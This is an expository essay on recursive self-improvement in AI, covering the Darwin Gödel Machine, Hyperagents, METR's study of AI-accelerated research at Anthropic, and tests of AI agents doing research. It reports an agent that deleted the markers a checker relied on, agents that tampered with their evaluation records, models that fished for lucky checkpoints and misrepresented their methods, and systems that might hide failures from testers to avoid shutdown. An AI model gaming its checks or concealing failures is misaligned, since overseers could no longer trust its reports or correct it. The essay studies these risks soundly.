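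Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, concluded that a program that repeatedly rewrites itself without any outside information could gain very little knowledge. Anyone can reproduce its millionth version from the original program and the number one million, which takes only 20 binary digits to write. The shortest description of the *n*th version can therefore be only about log *n* bits longer than that of the original.

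Mahoney's limit concerns how much information a program contains, not how well the program uses it. Yudkowsky objected that a useful AI would not be isolated, and that its shortest description did not have to grow for it to do important things. Chess supports his second point, because the rules fit on a page but working out how to play well takes an enormous amount of computation. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play well by playing against itself, and Turchin and Denkenberger report that it surpassed the best human players within hours.

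Yampolskiy also gives an informal proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program cannot solve a problem but can turn itself into one that does, then it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning would imply that anyone who can learn Chinese already speaks it. The proof does not distinguish between what a system can do now and what it could do after more work.

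His concern about self-understanding is harder to dismiss. A system's complexity might grow faster than its ability to understand itself, so early improvements would prevent later ones. A complete model of itself would also take up all its memory. The usual remedy, which Turchin and Denkenberger suggest, is a simplified model, but the system might then miss how a change in one part affects another.

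Testing may be the most practical limit on self-improvement. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm a 1% improvement. Even that may be too few, because a program that wins 5,050 games out of 10,000, with no draws, is only one standard deviation above an even score. At the same win rate, it would take about 40,000 games to reach two standard deviations. If the advantage were half as large, it would take about 160,000. As an AI's improvements get smaller, it therefore needs much more testing to find out whether each one is real.

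More complex systems also have more ways to fail, and Yampolskiy warned that small errors could accumulate from one version to the next. If each new version had a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that testing missed, the chance of getting through 100 versions without such a fault would be about 37%.

The total gain could still be large. Turchin and Denkenberger listed about 30 kinds of improvement, in areas such as hardware, learning and code, and supposed that each only doubled the AI's ability. If the gains multiply, the AI ends up with 2³⁰, or about a billion, times its original ability, even if no improvement leads to another. If they add, it ends up with only 31 times. The main evidence that gains multiply is one study of computer chess, in which the benefits of faster processors and of more processors multiplied. That is a narrow basis for assuming that 30 very different improvements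 would do the same.

### Time that thinking cannot remove

If a seed AI is a developing system, it faces a further delay, because experience, experiments and teaching take time. Suppose a delivery robot spends eight days working out a better way to learn routes and two days trying it on the streets. If it thinks a hundred times faster, the cycle drops from ten days to 2.08 days. With infinitely fast thinking, the cycle would still take two days, so faster thinking alone could never make it more than five times as fast.

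A fixed delay also changes the shape of growth. If each generation of chips in Yudkowsky's puzzle takes an extra two months to manufacture, the first doubling takes 20 months, the next 11, then 6.5, with later times approaching two months. Growth can still be extremely fast, but computing speed no longer becomes infinite after 36 months.

Yudkowsky recognised that faster thinking might not speed up research that depends on equipment. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might make no more progress, because they would still have to wait for telescopes. Mathematicians are limited almost entirely by their own thinking. He suspected that most research was closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night, and they would keep their equipment running if it were the main constraint. He also expected fast thinkers to put much of their effort into building faster instruments, though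 he accepted that this takes longer than rewriting an algorithm.

Changes to how the machine learns are particularly slow to test, because their benefit may appear only after it has learned several more skills. Yampolskiy notes that even a human baby, with hardware well suited to the purpose, needs decades of education to reach adult performance.

Simulation can shorten much of this. AlphaZero could play millions of games quickly because a computer can simulate chess and Go perfectly from their rules. A simulated town is less reliable, since it includes only what its makers know about towns. The robot could practise there first, but it would still have to try its methods on real streets.

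Copies can also gather experience in parallel. A thousand robots can collect nearly three years' worth of driving in a day, and robots in a colder country can learn about ice in July. But Turchin and Denkenberger expect the benefit to grow only with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 100 to 1,000 would add no more than going from 10 to 100. Yudkowsky also thought that more minds would help less than faster or better ones.

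Yudkowsky pointed to Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the world. More than 50,000 people took part and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, yet Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online discussions, and admitted that this made the game much weaker evidence. AIs might also cooperate better than the voters did, because they could copy a skill or a half-finished analysis directly.

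Parallel work helps least when each lesson depends on the one before, which is common in a developing system. A thousand robots cannot practise a technique that none of them has invented. But once one robot has learned it, the others can copy the result without going through the earlier lessons themselves.

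## Self-improving systems built on language models

A language model that can write programs can also edit its agent code, the software it runs in, which gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. Agent code is short and readable, unlike the model's weights, the learned numbers that hold most of its abilities, so many self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 rewrite their agent code and leave the weights unchanged. These systems differ in how much else they can change and in who judges the changes.

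### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites itself. Unlike the original Gödel machine, which needed a proof before it made a change, this system makes the change first, tests the result and keeps a growing archive of agents. Jeff Clune, one of the paper's senior authors, had argued in 2019 for algorithms that generate AI.

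The archive starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, following a procedure that people wrote, and proposes one new feature.
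3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code. The copy is its child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and promising children attempt more.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems from real Python projects, and solving one may require editing several files. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks involve writing one file from scratch. The researchers also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed.

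| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system, best agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the best agent's score probably fell from 38.0% because the system had chosen that agent for doing well on those 50 tasks.

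In the third row, the starting agent made every change, so the improver never got better. This weak self-improvement still raised the best score by 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and by 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. It therefore achieved more than half of the full system's gain. The other 10 or 11 points are evidence of strong self-improvement, in which better coding agents are also better at rewriting themselves. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the improver stayed the same.

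The archive mattered even more, because it kept versions that scored lower than their parents. The line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two such versions, at rounds 4 and 56, before later changes raised the score above every earlier agent's. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

The discoveries were ordinary good engineering. The agents learned to view a file by line numbers, to replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one. These changes also helped other models. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the SWE-bench run. When they substituted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.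 Other transfers were much weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot, where it was tested with OpenAI's o3-mini, scored little more than one percentage point above the starting agent when it ran on either Claude model.

On SWE-bench, the best agent matched the best open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked, but not the best commercial ones. The run took about two weeks, during which the model's weights, the tasks and the rule for choosing parent agents stayed fixed, and agents were judged by their benchmark scores.

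In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as plain text, without running anything, and then reported that all the tests had passed. The agent code added markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool, and a checker searched for the same markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the tool use was fake. After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem. Another had cheated by deleting the markers, which it had been instructed not to change. The checker therefore found nothing, and the agent scored a perfect 2.

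Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents and found that agents cheated more often when they could see it. Hiding the code helped, but the agents could still tamper with the records used to evaluate them. Eurisko's credit-stealing heuristic had exploited the same kind of weakness, because Eurisko could edit a record that its evaluation relied on.

### Changing the procedure that makes the changes

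The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself only because the tasks it is tested on and the editing of its own code are both programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code. People also wrote the procedure that turns test results into the next proposed change, and the system could not alter it.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also led by Jenny Zhang, removed that restriction by putting a task agent and a meta agent into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the whole program, including itself. This is the self-editing improver *M* from the earlier notation, with a language model doing the editing.

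They tried it on two subjects outside programming. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In robot training, it wrote the reward function used to teach a simulated four-legged robot to move. The practice task was walking forward, but the final test was raising the robot's body as high as possible, which is best done by jumping. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

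| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents with no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros in paper review exaggerate the contrast. The starting agent scored 0 because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning that format. The difference between Hyperagents and the version that people had adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but Hyperagents did the adaptation itself, which had previously required an engineer.

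To test the improver directly, the team took programs that had evolved on paper review and robot training, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent's best results had a median score of 0.0, while the evolved programs reached 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. The programs' transferable skill was therefore mostly in improving agents, which is the best evidence so far of strong self-improvement in a system of this kind.

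However, early experience seems to have affected how quickly the system learned more than how well it eventually performed. When the team let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, the experienced programs reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance.

The evolved meta agents had written their own tool for tracking scores across generations and a memory for their conclusions, though nobody had told the system to keep such a record. In one entry, they wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two. In a later entry, they wrote that an attempted correction had gone too far, because version 66 accepted 94% of the papers. The next change tightened the criteria again.

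Zhang and colleagues kept the weights, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents fixed in their main experiments, although they also made a preliminary attempt to let the system edit that rule. They accept that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names one other system with an editable improvement procedure, Gödel Agent, which patches its own code while running. Other successors changed different parts of the design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. This should help with changes whose benefits appear late, since a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent makes new tools for itself during a task instead of between rounds.

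### Changing the weights

Better agent code helps a model use what it has learned, but does not teach the model anything new. Zhang and colleagues considered letting the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the code that trains its model, but left this for future work because training takes so much computing.

Methods for training a model on its own output already exist. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, classify them by which parts of the system can change. In the simplest, the model answers many questions, a fixed checker picks out the correct answers, and training on those changes the weights. In others, the model also invents the questions or judges the answers itself. But people still choose the architecture and the algorithm that adjusts the weights, so the system changes only part of how it learns. Weston and Foerster reserve "recursive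 self-improvement" for a system that changes all of these, and in December 2025 they still called it theoretical.

Researchers have built systems that update their weights from data they generate or from interaction, but updating a widely used model this way after release is awkward. Suppose a delivery company's robots all run on one shared model. If the model learns from a robot in Oslo that a certain kind of street is usually icy, the robots in Cairo become more cautious too. Giving every robot its own weights would avoid this, but the company would then have to store thousands of models and check each one for catastrophic forgetting. It is simpler to write the fact in a text file that the Oslo robots read. If a lesson is worth keeping for everyone, the developers can train the next model on it.

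AI systems now help with that training. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and is judged by a fixed measure such as the model's prediction error. In another, agents working in parallel found better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. This work improved Luna but did not change Sol's own weights.

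### The company as the improving system

If the whole company is counted as the self-improving system, very little has to stay fixed. People and models together change the weights, the training data, the learning algorithm and the agent code.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed | What judges a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent code | Weights, tasks, procedure for proposing changes, rule for choosing parents | Benchmark scores |
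| Hyperagents | Agent code, including the improver | Weights, tasks, scoring, rule for choosing parents | Benchmark scores |
| Self-training | Weights and training data | Architecture and learning algorithm | A fixed checker or the model |
| AI company | All of these, between one model and the next | Little, in principle | Staff, benchmarks and customers |

The most detailed study of such a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks on the study. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

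By one estimate, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The index has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" means only twice as many points a year.

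METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI would therefore account for about 40% of the company's current progress, or a little more if it was already contributing before October 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

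The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed on how much AI had sped up the company's research. The public version stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

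A simple model suggests how large the effect on individual researchers could be. METR (2026) considered researchers who had spent half their time coding before AI and whose output of code then rose eightfold. If *β* is the share of time spent coding and *M* the increase in code, one standard formula puts their productivity at

*M*^*β* = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times what it was. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the result falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It would fall further if the new code were merely longer. And a more productive researcher doesn't speed up the company to the same extent if experiments have to wait for computers.

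*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's second study that November, found that public models were improving quickly at this kind of work and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. One of METR's measures is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Anthropic also reports that models could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one benchmark in 2024, and that fifteen months later the benchmark was too easy to be useful.

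These figures measure ability, not feedback, since time horizons would also lengthen if people did all the research with more money and computers. METR's comparison of Anthropic's pace before and after October 2025 comes closer to measuring feedback, because METR tried to separate AI's contribution from everything else.

### Giving an AI the whole project

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has divided a company's research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one. Two other studies tested whether an AI could do a whole project alone.

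*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch asked models to invent a better way of training models. This is the crucial skill for a seed AI because it means improving the machinery by which the system learns. Epoch compared the models' methods with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access.

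Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal running times, it achieved 15% of the gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups presented the methods as new and useful, so a researcher would have had to check everything.

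Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, still did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Evidently the models had trouble carrying out the idea even when they had it.

Kirgis and colleagues set a less well-defined task. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. But the original papers' authors, who graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

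The agents' main weakness was judgement. They proposed sensible hypotheses, much like the human authors' own, but rejected them based on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers criticised the drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent code, failed in nearly all the same ways.

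Both studies are small, with one technique in the first and two papers in the second, and Kirgis and colleagues' graders knew that an AI had written the work. The companies have also released better models since. These failures don't contradict METR's finding of a large speed-up. An agent that does excellent engineering but abandons good ideas too early is a poor independent researcher, but it can be very useful to a person who decides which ideas to pursue.

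### Who is leading whom?

These studies suggest that Anthropic in late 2026 was between the third of Yudkowsky's four stages, in which progress still depends on people's creativity, and the fourth, in which the AI makes much the same kinds of improvement as its programmers. Its models' engineering was at the fourth stage, but the tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that choosing and judging research ideas was still at the third. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to place because, although it made every change to its agent code itself, people had supplied the language model that made this possible.

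Yudkowsky's separate scale for how far one improvement leads to another is harder to apply. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. But a company keeps adding staff and computers, and nobody has measured how long its progress would continue without these additions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away if METR's results are naively extrapolated. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation needs caution because it extends a trend about a year old at one company, and the size of that trend depends heavily on the method of analysis.

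Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, uses the phrase "lossy self-improvement", which suggests that some of the gain is lost in each round. The misleading write-ups in Epoch's test are one possible source of loss. Suppose an experiment takes a researcher ten days, and an agent can do it overnight, but the researcher needs two days to check the result. The researcher can then complete at most five times as many experiments, however fast the agent becomes. If half of the agent's results are worthless, the limit falls to two and a half times. Such loss slows improvement but does not necessarily stop it, and it would shrink if models became more reliable or better at checking one another.

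Weston and Foerster argued instead that people and AI should improve each other. They thought this would be faster and safer than removing people, because people and AI are good at different things. They noted that past breakthroughs in AI had taken researchers many false starts, and argued that anything that made researchers better would bring the next breakthrough sooner. They proposed creating benchmarks for how well an AI collaborates on research, from choosing a problem to analysing the errors, and training AI to collaborate better.

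The 2026 studies fit the claim about speed fairly well for now. The acceleration METR found came from teams of people and models, while models working alone did badly. But that fit depends on people continuing to contribute something the models lack, and Weston and Foerster expected AI to overtake people in more and more respects. The METR study also measured improvement only in the models, not in the researchers. Foerster also co-authored *Hyperagents*, so enthusiasm for one approach evidently does not rule out working on the other.

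Clune argues for open-ended search because a search that accepts only immediate gains gets stuck. It should also keep versions that are different and might lead to improvements later. The comparison runs without an archive strongly support this for agent code. Zhang and colleagues would go further and have the system invent new tasks as its abilities grow, because it eventually learns all it can from a fixed set. It is less clear how the method would apply to the largest models. The Darwin Gödel Machine could produce 80 children because each was a small change to a program. No company could train 80 versions of its largest model to see which had the best descendants, though it could do so with small models and hope that the results also held for large ones.

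### Where the development went

Language models are the best counterexample to the view that a machine must develop to work in an open domain. They can translate contracts, find bugs, explain proofs and work on an enormous range of other subjects without learning anything permanent, because their weights stay fixed after release.

Language models are counterexamples to the strong version of the developing-system view, which holds that every individual machine must keep rebuilding itself while in use. But the model is only part of the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its SWE-bench score from 20% to 50% without any change to the model's weights, so there was a lot of room to improve the software around the model. The notes in Hyperagents on which reviewers were too harsh also came from experience and were stored outside the weights.

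The company makes slower and deeper changes between one model and the next, when it can alter what the model learns from, how it learns and how the result is judged. Each model depends on earlier ones, which write code for its training, generate some of its data and help to evaluate it. By the test used earlier, new versions count as development when a system's own experience or intelligence helps to produce them. That excludes a routine software update written entirely by people, but a model that Sol helped to train passes the test in part.

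Development therefore still occurs, but in the organisation as a whole, which changes the original claim. Almost any organisation develops if its tools, methods and staff all count as parts of it. Intel's engineers, for example, used each generation of chips to design the next. An AI company differs to the extent that its product does some of the thinking. METR tentatively estimates that Anthropic would still progress at about 60% of its present pace without AI assistance. On that estimate, Anthropic is a human research project with a very capable assistant, and not yet a seed AI with human helpers.

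The released model can also keep working without the company. If the company closed, a copy of the model could still translate contracts as well as before. Someone could keep improving its agent code, and the model could read the manual for a programming language invented after its training. But it would have to read that manual again for every new task unless somebody trained it.

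## Goals, testing and law when a system keeps changing

Developers can test a language model with fixed weights in the same form that customers will use. A system that keeps learning soon differs from the one its developers tested. Any product can encounter a situation its tests left out, but a changing system may also respond differently to a situation it has already handled well.

### The gate and the dog

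Suppose a company tests a delivery robot in a yard with closed gates and a few dogs. The robot cannot open gates, so it stops at each one and calls for help. In 500 deliveries it never lets a dog out, so the company puts it on sale. A year later the robot has taught itself to lift a latch, which saves time. It opens a garden gate, leaves the parcel at the door and goes away without closing the gate, and a dog walks into the road.

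The robot had passed the test only because it was weak, and none of the 500 deliveries could have shown that it wasn't careful. The same test would catch the problem now, but only if somebody thought to repeat it even though the robot had never failed.

A change to how the system acquires skills makes even more of the evidence out of date. Suppose the company had also found that the robot needed twenty successes with a new trick before using it everywhere. If the robot later cuts this to two, the company has much less time to notice a bad habit.

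Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most tests of intelligent systems since Turing's had measured performance at a single moment and ignored adaptation. They wrote performance as *P*(*X*, *A*, *K*), where *X* is the task, *A* is the part of the system that stays the same and *K* is what it has learned. A test at release measures *P*(*X*, *A*, *K*₀). A year later, the robot's customers depend on *P*(*Y*, *A*, *K*₁), because both the task and the system's knowledge have changed. Only *A* is the same, and *A* is small in a seed AI because much of the learning procedure can change too.

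Bieger and colleagues wanted to measure learning, including how long a system takes to reach a given level of performance, how much it retains and how much old knowledge helps with new tasks. They also wanted to know whether a system would adapt its behaviour to new situations without changing its core values. They acknowledged that most of their questions still lacked good answers.

### Content, acquisition and structure

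In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used "Friendly" for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. He divided the task of building one into three problems, which the robot can illustrate:

- **Content** is making a particular decision correctly. The robot shuts the gate behind it.
- **Acquisition** is being able to learn what is right. After one complaint about a dog, the robot works out that it should also shut the doors of hen houses.
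- **Structure** is wanting to learn what is right. The robot treats the complaint as evidence that it had the wrong aim, and doesn't just look for customers who never complain.

Yudkowsky thought that structure was the only part unique to Friendly AI. Acquisition, or learning the content, was probably harder, but any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning. He also thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes. An AI with a sound structure could correct mistakes in its content, so each one would be a small risk.

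The structure he proposed starts with an AI that is unsure of its own goals and treats what its programmers type as evidence about what those goals should be. If a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects it, the AI can learn that the keystrokes express an intention and can express it wrongly. Later it learns that programmers also make mistakes in their thinking. Eventually it applies the same reasoning to its own code, and treats the code only as evidence of what somebody once thought it should contain.

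### Goals that survive a redesign

A self-modifying AI can change any part of itself, including its goals, so its programmers cannot force it to keep the goals they gave it. Yudkowsky expected it to judge each proposed change by the goals it already had. An AI that wanted to help people would reject a harmful new goal because it would foresee the results.

This reasoning protects bad goals as well as good ones. A robot that cared only about speed would refuse a change that made it care about dogs. So from early on, the AI has to regard its goals as possibly mistaken.

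The reasoning also covers only deliberate changes whose effects the AI can foresee, but ordinary learning can do damage without the AI deciding to change anything. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a programmer asks an AI the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "Six-thirteen" because it has formed a habit of starting with "six". Yudkowsky thought an AI would want to prevent such habits and would get better at it. But he saw a real risk of catastrophe in habits that affect how the AI changes its goals.

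He held that goals must survive drastic changes of architecture because a safety designer has to prepare for the hardest case, in which the AI redesigns itself quickly with nobody to correct it along the way. A cautious forecaster would instead assume that self-improvement will be slow and need human help. In the same way, someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is cautious to expect half the likely traffic, while the bridge's engineers are cautious to plan for ten times the likely traffic, most of it heavy trucks.

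Yudkowsky therefore rejected built-in prohibitions of the kind found in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Programmers could add code that made a young AI believe the sky is green, but a mature AI would notice the conflict with everything else it knew and correct the belief. But if they deleted a fast sorting routine, the AI would eventually reinvent it because it would still be useful. He wanted safeguards that the AI would reinvent in the same way, since "Any subgoal that cannot be self-produced is unstable."

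The programmers also had to add each safeguard before the AI could make the mistake it was meant to prevent. For example, the AI should doubt its goals before it can resist changes to them. But an AI's ability to improve itself rapidly depends on its computing power and its skill at rewriting code, not on how much anyone has taught it about goals. If the AI improved faster than the programmers could add safeguards, they would have to ask it to wait while they caught up, a prospect that made Yudkowsky "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous".

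Nobody built this design, and it would be hard to apply to a language model because it assumes that the AI explicitly states its goals and the reasons for them. Whatever aims a language model has are spread through its weights, where neither the model nor its makers can read them directly.

### Teaching under pressure

Steunebrink proposed testing the machine as it is taught. His experience-based AI changes itself in small, reversible steps, so its teachers could correct it while it was still weak. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, reports that Steunebrink and his colleagues were working out what to teach such a machine, in what order, and how to test its understanding. After each test, the teachers would go on to the next lesson, repeat the last one or return to the design stage.

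A pressure test checks whether a machine keeps to a constraint when doing so makes its task harder. Steunebrink's *About Understanding and Values* gives such a test five parts: a task, an agent, pressure, a stakeholder and consequences. For example, a robot's task might be to deliver ten parcels in an hour, with the constraint that it must shut a gate to keep a dog in. A stiff latch supplies the pressure, because shutting the gate would make the robot late. The dog's owner is the stakeholder, and the consequence is either a late parcel or a lost dog. A robot that shuts the gate only when it has time to spare would fail.

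Steunebrink wanted the machine to be most open to new constraints early in life. It would become less open as its understanding of each constraint settled, until the constraint became a value. He said these values had to be stable before the machine could stop anyone from switching it off, by force or by persuasion. Because so much would depend on the teachers, he suggested laws on who may teach a young machine.

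Closing the machine to later influence would also preserve any mistakes its teachers had made by then, whereas Yudkowsky wanted goals to remain open to correction. Steunebrink expected corrupted values to be detectable because they would cause logical inconsistencies, which make a machine less effective. But a machine can be consistent and effective while having the wrong values. The robot that cares only about speed, for example, has no conflicting goals.

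### Systems that keep producing surprises

A curriculum works best if the teachers know roughly what the machine will become. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, questioned how far anyone can know this in open-ended search, where an algorithm keeps producing new things instead of working towards one fixed target. The designers may hope for a beneficial intelligence, but the algorithm rewards a proxy that they think will lead to one. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents will have aims of their own, which may match neither the proxy nor what the designers hoped for.

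Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, which gave people sexual desire, but they later invented contraception. Ecoffet and colleagues thought that nearly everything of moral worth came from people going beyond what evolution had rewarded, so they did not see this as simply a failure. Designers might therefore want a machine to outgrow the incentives that shaped it, although they would have little control over the direction it took.

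The evidence on steering such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest damaged the ecology and failed to control it. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed an experiment to measure how predictable a search is. Researchers would run the search for a fixed time, copy it, and let each copy continue with different random events. If the copies stayed similar, a test of one would be good evidence about the others, but if they diverged, each would need its own tests.

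They also suggested a benchmark in which a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is harder than ordinary testing because the search must avoid bad behaviours without first seeing their results. They made few confident recommendations. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance suited to an earlier stage can stop working, so people would have to keep updating it.

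Clune argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that open-ended methods can also improve safety, because they can search automatically for a model's surprising abilities and failures. He has a stake in this, since he recently co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on self-improving AI. Such a search can try many more situations than people would think of, perhaps including the latch, but its results also go out of date when the system changes.

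### What repeated tests can miss

Rare failures are harder to rule out when a system changes between tests. If a fixed product passes 1,000 realistic trials without a failure, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. Now suppose the robot changes every month and passes 100 trials a month for ten months. It has also passed 1,000 trials, but the current version has passed only 100, so the same calculation gives a limit of about 3%. The earlier trials still count as evidence if the changes were small, but the trials alone don't show how small the changes were.

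Even 0.3% may be too high. In a fleet that makes 100,000 deliveries a day, it would allow 300 failures daily.

Changes can also do harm between tests. If the company tests its robots once a month and a harmful change can happen at any time, the robots will run with it for about two weeks on average before the next test. The company could hold back each change until it passed a test, but the robots would then be more like a product with frequent new versions.

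Some systems behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully applied the pollution controls only then. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a learning system might acquire a similar rule without anyone intending it, if it was rewarded for passing tests and the tests were easy to recognise. Eurisko's credit-stealing heuristic and the Darwin Gödel Machine's deleted markers show that self-changing programs can exploit the way people measure them.

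A system that can plan may have another reason to mislead its testers, which is to conceal failures that would lead people to shut it down. Kumar's notes on a 2016 workshop mention this possible incentive. Yudkowsky had proposed copying an AI's thoughts, in readable form, to storage it could not alter, so that any decision to hide something would be recorded before the AI could act on it. But this requires a complete and readable record, and he also advised designers to assume that an AI could probably hide its thoughts if it tried.

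### Software that learns after sale

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale and another after any "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose.

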